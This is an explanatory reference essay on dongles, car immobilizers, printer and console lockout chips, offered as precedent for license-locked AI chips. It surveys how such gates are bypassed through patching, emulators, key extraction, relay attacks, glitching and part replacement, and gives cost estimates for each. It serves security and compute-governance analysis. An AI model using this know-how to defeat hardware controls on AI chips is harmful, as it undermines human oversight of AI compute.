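# Dongles, immobilizers, cartridge chips and console locks as precedents for locking AI chips

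## How an attached part can lock a device

A hardware lock keeps a device from working until a separate part, or a circuit inside the device, enables it. Manufacturers have fitted such locks for more than forty years. Some business software of the 1980s ran only while a small plug called a dongle was in one of the computer's ports. A modern car will not start without the chip in its key, many printers reject toner without the maker's chip, and a game console runs only the games its maker has approved. Manufacturers' motives include preventing unpaid copying, preventing car theft and protecting the profit on ink. The locks all use much the same engineering and can be defeated in much the same ways.

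The subject now matters to AI policy because *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and other works describe AI chips that would run only under a license, with protection that might have to withstand attack by a state. If an AI chip needed approval from a security part before it ran, could its owner remove, imitate or bypass that part? Older locks are relevant because in most of them, too, the attacker was the owner. *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques* points out that the buyer of a computer has full control over the machine on which the protected program runs, whereas someone who taps a network controls only the messages on it.

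In all these cases, the host is the device being controlled, whether a computer, car, printer, console or AI chip. The token is the separate part whose presence or response the host requires. The gate is the whole mechanism that stops or limits the host until approval arrives.

### Four ways to attach a gate

The simplest arrangement is a query gate, in which software on the host queries the token and continues only if the answer is right. *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), describes dongles that work this way. The crudest held only a serial number, and the most common carried out a short cryptographic exchange. However good the exchange, whether the software continues depends on a single check in the host's own software, which the owner can access.

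A blocking gate takes the decision out of the host's software. Processors have a reset pin that keeps them from executing anything while its voltage stays at a certain level. A lock chip wired to that pin can hold the host in reset until it receives the right answer, or it can cut some other signal that the host needs. Editing the host's program doesn't defeat the lock, because the host can't run any program while it is blocked. The weak point is instead the wire from the lock chip, which an owner with a soldering iron can cut or connect to something else.

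In a supply gate, the token provides something the host needs and lacks. The most expensive dongles in Anderson's account performed a critical part of the program's computation. Guardant, a dongle maker, advises software firms to encrypt data so that only the dongle can decrypt it. If a customer then deletes the calls to the dongle, the program can't read that data. Satellite television worked in a similar way. The operator broadcast a scrambled picture, and a smartcard (a plastic card with a tiny computer in it) computed the changing keys that the set-top box used to unscramble it. Anderson says the split had a commercial reason, which was to keep the expensive circuitry in a long-lived box and the secrets in a cheap card that the operator could replace after a hack. A gate is renewable if its maker can change its secrets or checks after sale.

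The token has to supply something that is hard to get elsewhere. Every set-top box tuned to the same program needed the same keys, so one subscriber could record the keys and post them online, and other people could use them to unscramble their own recordings. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), another chapter of the same book, describes a worse mistake in one generation of television cards. A separate cryptographic chip always computed the key and passed it to the card's main processor, which decided whether to release it, so hackers tapped the wire between the two chips to get the key.

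A built-in gate puts the check inside the processor. Sony's PlayStation 2 console of 2000 had one half of a cryptographic exchange in its graphics chip and the other half in small chips inside approved accessories. This leaves the owner no lock chip to unsolder from the host and no exposed wire between the check and the circuits that act on it. The check is also hard to find because it is one small circuit in a large chip; Anderson reports that rival accessory makers needed several years and millions of dollars to catch up. The drawback is that a built-in check usually begins in the boot ROM, the first code that a chip runs. The factory fixes this code in silicon, so no later update can repair a mistake in it.

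### One challenge and response

Early electronic keys sent a fixed code. *Test Drive* (2011), a blog post on car security, explains that anyone who recorded the code could replay it to the car, and that cheap "code-grabbers" soon made this practical. Attackers could also guess the code. A 16-bit code has 65,536 possible values, so finding the right one takes about 32,768 tries on average. Anderson (2020) calculates in *Protocols* that this takes under an hour at ten tries a second. Manufacturers doubled the length to 32 bits, which defeated guessing, but attackers could still record and replay the code.

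The remedy was to make the right answer different every time. In a car, the engine controller (the host) and the chip in the key (the token) share a secret number, K, which is never transmitted. When the driver puts the key in the steering lock, the controller picks a random number, N, and sends it to the key by short-range radio as a challenge. The chip, which can draw its power from the same radio signal, joins N to its own identity number, T, and encrypts the pair with K. Its response consists of T and the encrypted pair, written {T,N}K. The controller decrypts the pair with K and lets the engine start if it finds the N it just sent.

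An eavesdropper who has recorded one challenge and its response can't reuse them, because N will be different next time. Slides from the University of Cambridge (2025) compare the full exchange with a cheaper, one-way design in which the token picks the number itself, so the host has to keep track of which numbers it has already accepted. Anderson describes an early prepaid electricity meter in South Africa that compared each number only with the last one, so a customer could buy two low-value codes and enter them alternately forever.

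Even a flawless exchange shows only that something holding K answered, not that it was the original token or that it was nearby. Anderson calculates that, given the speed of light, a correct response within 20 milliseconds guarantees only that a holder of the key is within about 2,000 miles.

### Ways round a gate

In the oldest attack, the attacker leaves the token alone and patches the host's software so that it skips the check or treats every answer as correct. Hobbyists did this to dongle-protected programs for sport, competing to publish unlocked versions soon after release. They used a debugger, a tool that steps through a program as it runs. According to Anderson, even paying customers often took the unlocked copies, since these were easier to back up and often more reliable. Patching works best against query gates, because against a supply gate the attacker must first capture what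 the token supplies. Console makers responded by building machines that run only code with the maker's digital signature, so a patched program will not start. Attackers then targeted the signature check.

An emulator imitates the token. *Types of Attack and Their Sentinel LDK Defense*, documentation from Thales, another dongle maker, describes two kinds. A limited emulator replays answers that the attacker recorded earlier. A full emulator computes new answers as the real token would, which requires the token's encryption key. A limited emulator is enough if the host picks its challenges from a small set; otherwise the attacker needs a full one.

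An attacker usually gets that key by buying a token and taking it apart. Anderson describes thirty years of secret extraction from smartcards. A milliliter of fuming nitric acid dissolves the packaging, and a fine needle can then pick up the data passing between the processor and its memory. Power analysis leaves the card intact and recovers the key from small variations in the current the chip draws. In 2016 Franck Courbon, Sergei Skorobogatov and Chris Woods used a scanning electron microscope to read a security chip's stored memory directly, with perhaps half a dozen wrong bits in total. Once attackers have the key, they can write an emulator or make a clone, a copy of the token that the host cannot distinguish from the original.

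In a relay attack, the attacker doesn't need to know the token's secret. The attacker passes the host's challenge to a genuine token some distance away and sends its answer back. Thieves do this to cars that unlock as the owner approaches, using one radio device beside the car and another near the front door of the house where the key is. Anderson compares this to getting a draw against a grandmaster at postal chess by playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves to the other. Stronger encryption doesn't prevent the attack, because the answer is authentic. To prevent it, the host has to measure how far away the token is by timing the radio signal precisely.

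Glitching attacks the electronics. A processor works in steps set by a clock, and the signals inside it must settle before each tick. If the supply voltage drops briefly, the signals arrive late and the chip stores a wrong value. An extra clock tick at the wrong moment has the same effect, so *SoK*, a survey of these methods by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), treats voltage and clock glitches as one technique. The attacker tries to corrupt the instruction that compares the answer or branches to "stop", so that the processor carries on as though the check had passed.

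Glitching is cheap. Liu and colleagues put the equipment at $50 to $600, compared with $500 to more than $50,000 for a laser that can hit a chosen spot on the chip. They stress that such figures are only estimates. They list a success rate of 1.4 percent for voltage and clock glitching, but a machine can repeat the attempt many times. If each try is independent, 300 tries at that rate give about a 98 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The attacker doesn't need inside knowledge either. *GlitchLab* (2026) models a physical attacker who has access to the circuit board and its power supply, but no source code and no earlier map of the moments when the chip is weak. Glitching matters most for built-in gates, because the owner can't get around them by cutting a wire.

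Finally, the attacker can replace the part that acts on the check. A car thief can install an engine controller already matched to a key he has, without having to defeat the original. This method works when the part is cheap compared with the rest of the machine. If the gate is built into the processor, the attacker must replace the processor, which may account for most of the device's value.

### What a break costs, and how far it spreads

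In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) contrasts mechanical locks with electronic hotel locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and success with one lock does not guarantee success with another of the same design. A flaw in an electronic hotel lock may let an attacker make a card that opens every door, and if he publishes his software, people with no skill can do it too. A class break is a defeat that, once found, works on every unit of a design with little effort or expense. In a per-unit break, the attacker must repeat the skilled labor on each unit.

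How a maker allocates secrets often determines whether breaking one unit compromises only that unit or all of them. Television cards often shared one universal key, so a pirate who extracted it could produce counterfeit cards in bulk, whereas a thief who breaks into a bank card can steal only from that account. Some parking-garage systems give each token its own key, which they derive by encrypting the token's serial number under a master key that stays with the garage. Someone who drills into one token can therefore copy only that token. Separate keys don't protect against a flaw that all units share, such as a check that the same patch can remove from every unit.

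Many real attacks fall between the two. An expert discovers the right moment for a glitch once, and afterwards somebody still has to solder a small circuit into every machine. A simple test, which is this reference's own and comes from no source, covers the whole range. An attack pays when

F/N + c < V

where F is the cost of finding the break, N the number of units unlocked, c the cost of unlocking each one and V the value of one unlocked unit.

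In an invented example, finding a way to break a lock costs $1,000,000, unlocking each unit then costs $50, and an unlocked unit is worth $200. Over 10,000 units, the total cost is $100 + $50 = $150 per unit, so the attack is profitable. Over 2,000 units, it is $550 per unit, so the attack loses money. The break-even point is about 6,700 units. If a better design forces an expert to spend a day on each unit, raising the cost of unlocking it to $800, the attack loses money however many units are unlocked. But if an unlocked unit is worth $20,000, attacking even the improved lock becomes profitable at 53 units.

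Anderson reports that Chinese firms charged about 30 cents per logic gate to reconstruct a chip's circuitry. A typical smartcard has 100,000 gates, so a working simulation of the card cost roughly $30,000. After that, each clone required only extracting one card's memory. He expected the price of cloning to keep falling as tools spread, so any estimate of F applies only to a particular date. Renewal raises the cost of cloning. When pirate television cards appeared, operators sent a command that switched legitimate cards to keys held in reserve, and the pirates' customers lost their picture until someone repeated the attack.

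The test applies to attackers who want to make a profit, but some have other motives. The hobbyists with debuggers worked for fun. A government that wants the unlocked machines for its own use decides what V is, and may pay far more than any commercial buyer would.

### How long a lock held

A lock's strength is usually measured by the time from its launch to the first public break. This is convenient because both dates are generally on record, but it can overstate the lock's strength if an earlier break was kept secret. Crypto-Gram (2001), Schneier's newsletter, points out that a flaw may lie undiscovered for years, and that whoever finds it may tell no one. A pirate with a profitable method has reason to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency has even more reason. The publication date is therefore only the latest possible date of the first break.

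A lock may also survive because nobody competent has tried to open it. Smartcards looked secure while phone companies used them mainly as SIM cards, the chips that identify a subscriber to the network. Anderson attributes this to the fact that a customer who hacked his own SIM gained only the ability to charge calls to his own account. Satellite broadcasters then used similar cards to restrict access to programs that people badly wanted. In 1993 the channel that showed *Star Trek* to much of Europe became encrypted, and no one in Germany could buy a legal subscription. Students started trying to break the cards, and by Anderson's account "everything got broken" in the late 1990s.

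SIM cards also show that a break can stay secret. Edward Snowden, who leaked American and British intelligence files, reported that the British agency GCHQ had hacked the process by which the manufacturer Gemalto loaded keys into its SIM cards, and had copied the keys of millions of them. GCHQ did not need to open any chips, and a count of published breaks would not have included this one until the leak.

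## Software dongles from the 1980s to today

A protected program sends bits through a computer's port to the dongle. The dongle's circuitry transforms them, and the program reads back the result and checks it. Early dongles used the parallel port, which was mainly for printers, or sometimes the serial port. Most of today's use USB. The switch to USB did little for security, which depends on what the dongle returns and what the program does with it.

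Dongle makers improved their designs over four decades, but old designs stayed in use alongside new ones. *Assessment of Dongle-based Software Copy Protection Combined with Additional Protection Methods* (Liutkevicius, Vrubliauskas and Kazanavicius, 2011) reports that simple dongles were still popular after some makers had begun selling dongles that could run part of the protected program.

### A fixed answer

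The simplest dongles returned the same answer every time. *Defeating a 40-year-old copy protection dongle* (Brant, 2026) describes one that was still in use at an accounting firm, on a computer running Windows 98. The firm wanted to move to modern software, and Brant was helping a friend there extract its old data. None of the accounting programs would run without the dongle in the parallel port.

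The programs' author had written them in RPG, a business language from IBM's midrange computers. Software West's compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable file, had converted them for the PC. Brant found that the compiler itself required the dongle and copied the same check into every program it produced.

The check took up only 144 bytes. It sent a series of values to the port, read the responses and combined them into one 16-bit number for the rest of the program to test. Brant noticed that the routine took no input from the program, so it had to return the same number every time. He therefore did not need to imitate or understand the dongle. He replaced the first four bytes of the routine with instructions to return a number immediately. The code allowed only one value for the upper half of that number, which left 256 candidates for the lower half, and a short script tried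 them until the program started.

Brant cautions that he may not have understood the whole scheme, and that a further check could turn up later. Software West may also have made poor use of a dongle that was capable of more. This was a familiar concern, and Meghreblian (2001), in *How secure are dongles for copy-protection?*, a post to a security mailing list, called the developer's own use of the dongle the weakest point of such systems.

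### Why one patched copy is enough

Brant changed the program without altering the dongle. A program is easy to copy, so a patch that works once works for everyone with the same version. His patched compiler also copies the patched check into every new program it produces. More often, according to Thales, a cracker distributes a small program that customers run to patch their own copies. The cost of unlocking each further copy, c in the cost test, is then close to zero.

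A lawsuit in Texas shows that a cracked copy of a program can reach people who had no part in cracking it. MGE, a maker of backup power supplies, had service software that required a dongle in the technician's laptop. Each dongle had an expiration date, a maximum number of uses and its own password. Judge Garza (2010), in *MGE UPS Systems Inc v. GE Consumer and Industrial Inc*, recounts that hackers published general instructions for defeating such dongles years after MGE had introduced its lock. Employees of a service company that General Electric later bought obtained a copy of the software from an unknown source. General Electric admitted to five uses of a cracked copy between 2000 and 2002, while MGE alleged 428. The expiration date and the limit on uses had no effect on cracked copies, because they ran without the dongle that enforced them.

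MGE had no evidence that the employees had cracked the software themselves. The court held that using a copy that someone else had cracked did not violate the US ban on circumventing copy protection. MGE could still sue for copyright infringement, but the court found that it had not proved its damages.

### Memory cells and secret algorithms

Makers next added memory to the dongle, where a software firm could store a customer's license, including details such as which features the customer had paid for or how many runs were left. But an attacker can read any memory that the program can read, and can then write an emulator that returns the same contents. An attacker who can also write to the memory can alter the license itself. Thales gives the example of a cracker turning a used-up license for a fixed number of runs into a permanent one. Its dongles therefore keep the license in a part of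 memory that the program can read but only a remote update can change.

Later dongles computed their answers. The program sent a challenge, and the dongle transformed it by a method that the maker kept secret. A program that could not compute the right answer itself had to choose its challenges from a stored list, for which its developer had collected the answers in advance. An attacker with a genuine dongle could therefore still record the challenges and answers and replay them later.

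Attackers usually put such an emulator in the driver, the software through which the program communicates with the dongle. They replace the driver and leave the program unchanged. The program sends its challenge as usual and receives the correct answer, although no dongle is attached.

A full emulator required the secret method and any key that went with it. Meghreblian reported that, as far as he knew, someone broke the HASP 3, from Aladdin's well-known line of dongles, in about 1998 by copying out its memory and finding two lookup tables there. Cryptographers have long advised against designs that rely on a secret method. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the nineteenth century, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

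Crackers did not find this easy. When another member of the list claimed that many hackers could readily write emulators, Meghreblian disagreed and called dongles "the Everest of cracking". Some years later, a website offered emulators made to order for HASP, Sentinel and other dongles, according to an advertisement reproduced in *Software Protection*, a lecture given in Moscow (Collberg, 2014). The seller based the price on the type of protection, not the price of the program, and promised that it would be very cheap by comparison. The advertisement suggests that customers no longer needed any skill of their own, though it does not prove that the emulators worked.

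### Encrypted programs and encrypted channels

Software firms could encrypt a program's files and keep the key in the dongle, so that the dongle supplied something the program needed. Thales' *License Dongles as Part of a Flexible Software Security Strategy* recommends this method and admits that a simple check for the dongle's presence is "easy to break", perhaps in a couple of hours. Thales notes that with encryption, a pirate needs physical access to the dongle at least once.

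A customer with a valid dongle may need to run an encrypted program only once to copy it. An ordinary processor cannot run encrypted instructions, so the program has to decrypt them into the computer's memory first, and the customer can copy them from there. Collberg's lecture describes XOM, a Stanford processor design that would decrypt a program only inside the chip. At the time of the lecture, nobody had built it in silicon.

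Liutkevicius and colleagues measured how much such extra layers delayed an attacker. They wrote a small program that read the identity number of a commercial USB dongle and stayed locked if the number was wrong, then attacked it with widely available tools. Versions in three programming languages took them about five to ten minutes each. Obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code to make it hard to follow, barely helped, and those versions took about three to eight minutes. The scrambling could not disguise the names of the dongle maker's functions, so the team searched for those names.

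Packing stores a program in compressed or encrypted form until it runs. It raised the time needed to break one version to about 15 minutes, with an old unpacking tool from the internet defeating most of the protection. The team failed to break another version, which combined packing with obfuscation, but believed they could have with the right tool. A commercial product would probably take more work to break, because the test program was tiny, the attackers had written it themselves, and the packer did not take its key from the dongle.

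Thales gives software firms the common advice to scatter many calls to the dongle through the program and to add misleading ones. Liutkevicius and colleagues argue that this delays an attacker by only a few more minutes. The program in their experiment was too small to settle the matter, but their objection is sound in principle, because each added call is still a call to the dongle that an attacker can look for.

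Newer dongles also encrypt the channel between the program and the dongle. Thales' Sentinel uses a different key in every session, so a recording from one session is useless in the next. This stops an emulator that only replays recorded answers, but an attacker can still patch the program. The program has to decrypt the dongle's answer before acting on it, and the attacker can change what happens after that. Copying the dongle itself is harder. Thales pairs each dongle's controller with its own memory, so the contents of one dongle will not work in another. Thales calls reverse-engineering the hardware extremely costly, but an attacker who can patch the program does not need to do it.

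### Moving code into the dongle

The best defense against patching is to keep part of the program off the computer, as the most expensive dongles do. A small processor in the dongle runs a few of the program's functions, so a cracker who deletes the calls to them has to recreate those functions. Later proposals for AI chips use the same idea, with security circuits that perform part of the chip's essential logic.

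Some functions are harder to rebuild than others. Suppose the function takes one 8-bit number and returns another. The cracker can send it all 256 possible inputs and record the answers in a table that replaces the dongle completely. If the input is 64 bits long, the same approach at a thousand queries a second would take nearly 600 million years. But if the function calculates sales tax, he can skip the table, look up the tax rules and write the function himself. The software firm therefore has to choose a function that is too large to tabulate and too unusual to guess. The cracker may also try to extract the code from the dongle's chip, as attackers have extracted secrets from smartcards. If he succeeds either way, he can put the rebuilt function into a patch that lets every user run the software without the dongle. Moving code into the dongle makes that patch harder to create, but no harder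 to distribute.

There is little evidence on how well this works. Liutkevicius and colleagues believed that dongles that run code would be very hard to break, but they tested only dongles that could not run code and left the others for later work. Speed is also a problem. An employee of the German dongle maker Wibu-Systems wrote in Computable, a Dutch-language trade magazine, that running program code inside a dongle was too slow for complex applications. His employer was promoting an alternative, but the claim is plausible because a processor that fits in a plug will be slower than the computer it is plugged into.

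The alternative, called Blurry Box, runs the code on the computer but reveals it only in fragments. According to Silicon Trust's *A new encryption paradigm for a new industrial age* (2017), the scheme splits each function into several variants, each of which gives correct results only for certain inputs. The dongle holds a separate key for each variant, and the system decrypts only those that match the current input. For example, a function that calculates the load on a bridge might have one variant for short spans and another for long ones. A cracker who has watched the program design only footbridges would have just the short-span variant, which gives wrong answers for longer spans. To collect the rest, he has to know which inputs to try, and traps and deliberate delays in decryption are meant to stop him from trying them all.

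In *Towards Efficient Software Protection Obeying Kerckhoffs's Principle using Tamper-proof Hardware*, Broadnax, Huber and colleagues present a scheme of this kind as the first practical one that remains secure when the attacker knows the method. Its security depends on the assumption that a hacker, however good at breaking cryptography, lacks the specialist knowledge needed to write the software he wants to copy. That is plausible for a teenager with a copy of an engineering package, but much less so for a rival engineering firm.

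### Wibu's contests

Wibu has tested its products publicly and announced each time that nobody had broken them. In 2001 it invited hackers to attack its WIBU-KEY dongle, and MacTech's *Copy Protection WIBU-KEY* reports that nobody broke it during the 285-day contest.

The 2007 contest, on a successor called CodeMeter, was closer to real piracy because every contestant received a working dongle along with the protected program. Wibu offered €32,768 to the first person to make the program run without the dongle and explain how, according to MacTech's *Wibu-Systems competes against hackers in an international contest* (2007). After six weeks, none of the 1,092 contestants had succeeded, according to MacTech's *International proof of security* (2007), which prints Wibu's press release. A few sent in partial solutions, and Wibu paid €1,000 for each. The dongle stopped many contestants by disabling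 its own license when it detected an attack, and some had to ask for a second activation.

In 2017 Wibu-Systems offered €50,000 to anyone who could make a game protected by the Blurry Box encryption scheme run without its dongle, and counted 315 participants. Silicon Trust's *Hackers fail to crack Wibu-Systems new encryption scheme Blurry Box* (2017) reports that two of them submitted solutions within the three weeks allowed, and that an outside jury of security researchers rejected both. The jury made this result more credible than the vendor's word alone, but the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which helped organize the contest, had also helped develop the scheme.

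The contests support the narrow claim that hundreds of interested people did not break these locks in a few weeks, as they surely would have broken the fixed-answer dongle in Brant's account, but they fall far short of proving that the products are secure. Wibu chose the tasks, set the time limits and announced the results. Three or six weeks is much shorter than the years it took for instructions for defeating dongles like MGE's to appear online, and a successful attacker might have kept quiet. The 2017 program was a small quiz game about a trip through Germany. Computable describes the task as making it run without an internet connection and the associated security component, which suggests that contestants may have reached the dongle only over the internet. If so, they could not have opened it. The 2017 contest also did not test code running inside a dongle, because Blurry Box runs the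 code on the computer.

### Flaws that dongle software brought to its hosts

A dongle needs software on the computer to communicate with it, and flaws in that software can let an outsider attack the customer who paid for the license.

*A silver bullet for the attacker* (2018), a study by the Russian company Kaspersky's industrial security team, ICS CERT, describes 14 vulnerabilities in the license service for Sentinel dongles. Sentinel then belonged to the SIM card maker Gemalto and is now a Thales product. The researchers kept finding the service on customers' computers during security tests. When someone first plugged in the dongle, a computer with internet access installed the service automatically, even if the screen was locked. The service then accepted connections from the network, and some of the flaws let an attacker run any code with the highest privileges in Windows. The service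 stayed on the machine even if the software that needed the dongle was removed.

The researchers found it odd that the developers had heavily protected the service against reverse engineering but left out standard defenses against a simple memory error. ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial systems, rated the severity of one flaw 9.9 out of 10 in its advisory *Gemalto Sentinel License Manager*. Many machines may have been at risk. Kaspersky ICS CERT cites a 2011 estimate that gave Sentinel 40 percent of the North American market for license control and more than 60 percent of the European one.

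Fixes reached users slowly because the people at risk were customers of Gemalto's customers. Kaspersky ICS CERT sent Gemalto details of 11 flaws in early 2017 and learned in late June, after repeated requests, that a patch existed. A private notice in July announced a new driver but did not mention the vulnerabilities it fixed. After the researchers published their findings, several software developers who used Sentinel contacted them. These developers had not known about the problem and were still using vulnerable versions.

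Wibu's CodeMeter had similar trouble in 2020. The security company Claroty found six vulnerabilities in it, and Siemens and Rockwell Automation, two large makers of industrial equipment, confirmed that their products were affected. CodeMeter encrypted its network messages, but a mistake in how it generated keys meant that a valid one could be found in a few seconds instead of days. The researchers could then write their own client and send commands to any machine running CodeMeter. In another attack, a malicious website could place a forged license on a visitor's computer. The forgery worked only for one type of license file, CmActLicense, so it was not a general break of Wibu's dongles.

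The 2007 contest tested the lock on a program, so it would not have revealed mistakes like these even if they had existed then. An attacker could also use them to keep software that depends on CodeMeter from working normally, according to *Wibu-Systems CodeMeter (Update F)*, an advisory from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. A factory that had paid for every license could therefore lose the use of its software because of flaws in the component that checked those licenses.

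### Why vendors still sell dongles

Thales says that software for home computers rarely has dongles. It now markets them for high-security sites where computers have no internet connection and cannot contact a license server, and for software written for a specific machine. It also markets them to firms that sell the same program on many different terms, since the vendor can change what a customer may use by changing the data in the dongle. Collberg writes that vendors reserve dongles for very expensive programs because a dongle adds to the cost of distribution, one with a battery eventually needs replacing, and a customer who loses one has to ask for another.

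Expensive programs also tend to have business customers, who can lose a lot if they are caught with a cracked copy. MGE, for example, sought more than $100 million from General Electric. A lock on such software only has to stop a customer with ten licenses from casually running twenty copies, even if an expert could defeat it. Anyone who goes further has to obtain a patched program and accept the legal risk.

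Dongles can cost honest customers money. Sound on Sound, a magazine for music producers, notes that a dongle lets musicians carry their licensed software between studios, but warns that the licenses on it represent the software's full value. A musician who loses the dongle will often have to buy the software again, even after registering it with the developer.

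## Lockout chips and modchips in game consoles, 1985 to 2000

Unlike a dongle maker, a console maker designs the whole machine and can build a lock into it. When Nintendo began selling the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES) in the United States in 1985, it put a lock chip in every console and a matching chip in every game cartridge. The lock gave Nintendo power over publishers as well as players, because publishers needed Nintendo's chip in their cartridges to sell NES games and had to accept Nintendo's terms to get it.

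### Two chips running one program

The two halves were identical chips running a program called 10NES. One pin was wired differently in the console and the cartridge, which made the console's chip act as the lock and the cartridge's chip as the key. In *The weird and wonderful CIC*, Segher (2010) reverse engineered the chip and found that it was a tiny computer with only 512 bytes of program in most versions.

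Nintendo's patent, *System for determining authenticity of an external memory used in an information processing apparatus* (Nakagawa, 1989), describes the sequence. When the player turns on the console, the lock chip holds the game processor and picture chip in reset, so no game can run. It then starts the key chip at the moment needed to synchronize the two, and they stay synchronized because they share a clock and execute the same number of instructions. Each chip computes a stream of data, sends it to the other and compares what it receives with its own result. If the data match, the lock chip releases the processor and the game starts. According to NESdev Wiki's *CIC lockout chip*, a mismatch in the consoles Nintendo sold made the lock chip pulse the reset line once a second, so the machine kept restarting.

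The lock chip timed how long a capacitor took to discharge, which varied a little, and used the result to select one of 16 streams. It then sent the selection to the key chip. This resembled challenge and response with only 16 possible challenges, and the secret was the program itself. Nintendo put a copy of that secret in every console and every cartridge, so extracting it from any one of them would be a class break.

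### Control of the reset line

The 10NES lock chip blocked games by resetting the game processor, which took no part in the check and would run any game unless it was reset. An attacker who could stop the chip from pulsing the reset line therefore didn't need to understand the 10NES program.

The most direct way to defeat the lock was to open the console and alter the lock chip. The Super Nintendo, the successor console, used the same scheme. Sanglard, a programmer who has written about it, explains that an owner could cut the lock chip's reset output, but that this also disabled the console's reset button. Cutting the pin that set the chip's role worked better, because the lock chip then behaved as a key chip, and key chips never reset the console. That one cut disabled the lock permanently, but every owner had to make it, and it voided the warranty. Few customers would do that to play one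 game, so the method was of little use to a company that wanted to sell unlicensed cartridges in shops.

Several such companies (Color Dreams, Camerica, AVE and AGCI) built a small circuit into their cartridges. It turned the console's 5-volt supply into a negative voltage and applied it to the lock chip, which froze. This was a crude relative of glitching, because the attacker needed only to stop the chip, not to make it skip a particular instruction. The attack worked because the lock chip had to act to block the console, so freezing it left the console running. If the processor had needed a steady signal from the lock chip to run, freezing the chip would have stopped the game. According to NESdev Wiki, one patented substitute for the key chip, which AVE used, probably could have worked only by stunning the lock chip by accident.

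Nintendo changed the console's circuit board in November 1990 to stop these attacks, according to Nerdly Pleasures (2014), a blog on old computers and consoles. The blog says the added part was a resistor, while NESdev Wiki describes diodes that protected the lock chip's data pins but not its reset pins. Nicole Express' *The Center Point Can Not Hold* describes a cartridge that sent its spike down the reset line instead. The new board did not affect consoles that Nintendo had already sold. For the new consoles, AVE sent players instructions for soldering a wire across a component on the board.

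In 1993 Nintendo released a version of the NES with no lock chip. With no chip to absorb the spike, the circuit in the attackers' cartridges would draw more and more power until something failed, so some cartridges had a switch to turn it off.

Another method was to use the key chip in a genuine cartridge. The British publisher Codemasters sold early NES titles such as *Micro Machines* in cartridges that worked only with a licensed game plugged into them, as Tedium (2018) recounts. Sellers of imported Super Nintendo games offered adapters with two slots, one for the foreign game and one for any local game the player owned. The adapter connected the local cartridge's key chip to the lock chip and the foreign cartridge's program to the processor. Sanglard remembers French advertisements from 1992 in which an imported game and an adapter together cost 794 francs, while the console cost 1,290.

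This was a relay attack across a few centimeters, and it worked because nothing tied the key chip to the game beside it. A commenter on Segher's post says that *Super Mario RPG*, a later game with an extra processor in its cartridge, would not start if it found no lock chip in the console. The commenter also says that moving one pin of that processor to a 5-volt supply removed the restriction. If so, the designers had again made the check depend on a single wire.

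### The Rabbit chip

Atari Games, which published console games through its subsidiary Tengen, wanted its own chip that could answer the console's lock chip correctly. *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (Judge Rader, 1992) recounts how it got one. In 1986 its engineers monitored the signals between the console and cartridge chips but could not work out the program. They then dissolved the chips layer by layer to read the code under a microscope, but still could not decipher enough of it.

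In December 1987 Atari Games gave in and bought a license. Nintendo manufactured the cartridges, limited each licensee to five new games a year and barred it from offering those games on rival systems for two years. Early in 1988 Atari's lawyer asked the US Copyright Office for a copy of the 10NES program, which Nintendo had registered there. He stated that Atari needed the program for an infringement case in which it was a defendant, but no such case existed.

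Once they had the Copyright Office's copy of the source code, the engineers peeled more chips, wrote out the ones and zeros by hand and used the copy to correct their mistakes. Atari then wrote a program called Rabbit for a different processor. That processor was faster than Nintendo's, so the programmers had to add pauses to stay in step with the lock chip. The resulting hardware emulator sent signals that the console could not distinguish from a genuine key chip's, and it required no voltage spike, switch or borrowed cartridge.

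Nintendo's chips had resisted a well-equipped competitor for about two years, but anyone willing to lie on a Copyright Office form could get a readable copy of their secret. The Office made the form stricter in 1991. GCHQ later obtained SIM card keys in a similar way, from copies kept outside the cards.

The program in Atari's Rabbit chip stayed secret longer, until 2006. That year, hobbyists who had made no progress with Nintendo's chip found a debugging function that made the Rabbit output its program, and they built a working copy. By 2010 other enthusiasts had read the code out of Nintendo's chips, and Segher published a commented version of it.

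### What the court decided

On September 10, 1992, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction that barred Atari Games from exploiting Nintendo's 10NES program. The case had not yet gone to trial, but the court found that Nintendo was likely to prove both that Atari infringed by copying source code it had no right to possess and that Atari's Rabbit program infringed because it was substantially similar to Nintendo's.

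The court found the Rabbit similar to Nintendo's program, though it accepted that the instructions differed line by line. The MIT Press Reader's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death* calls the Rabbit's code entirely different in its ones and zeros. But the Rabbit also did things that were unnecessary for unlocking a console, which the court took as strong evidence of copying. The Rabbit shut itself down when it received a wrong message, as Nintendo's key chip did, and it contained equivalents of instructions that Nintendo had deleted from its own program in 1987.

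The court also rejected the lower court's assumption that reverse engineering was itself infringement. A company may dissolve chips it rightfully owns and copy the code inside as far as necessary to understand the program's ideas. Copyright protects Nintendo's particular program for generating the data stream that unlocks the console, but not the idea of unlocking a console with a data stream. Experts had testified that many other programs could unlock the NES. A competitor who deciphered the chip without using the Copyright Office's copy, and then wrote a program with no leftover Nintendo code, would have had a much better defense.

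The lock chip could only compare signals, and the Rabbit's signals were correct. The court examined how Atari Games had produced them, and its injunction could keep the Rabbit off the market without any change to the millions of consoles that would accept it. This worked because Atari Games was a known company that sold goods openly and had to obey an American court. The ruling's reasoning about copied code would not have applied to a cartridge that froze the lock chip, since such a cartridge did not need to copy the 10NES program. Printer makers later brought their own copyright claims over the chips in toner cartridges.

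### Four letters on a disc

Sony's PlayStation, released in Japan in 1994, played games from CDs. A CD has no room for a key chip, so the disc itself had to serve as a token that home CD burners could not copy.

A CD stores data as pits along a spiral track, which the player's laser follows by constantly adjusting its position. On a licensed PlayStation disc, the track near the center also swings very slightly from side to side. The swing encodes the letters SCEI on Japanese discs, SCEA on American discs and SCEE on European discs. Hackaday's *Burning Your Own PS1 Modchip Is Easy* (2020) explains that Sony pressed this pattern into the disc at the factory and that regular burners could not reproduce it. According to the documentation for *PsNee, an open source stealth modchip for the Sony Playstation 1*, the drive's tracking electronics pick up the swing, a filter turns it back into letters,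 and a small controller chip compares them with the letters stored inside it. The same signal let the console detect copies and reject games from other regions.

The PlayStation's disc controller does not read a disc's data if the letters are missing or wrong. ConsoleMods' *PS1:Modchips* points out that changing only the boot ROM was useless because the controller ran its own test. In this respect, Sony's check was better than one in ordinary software.

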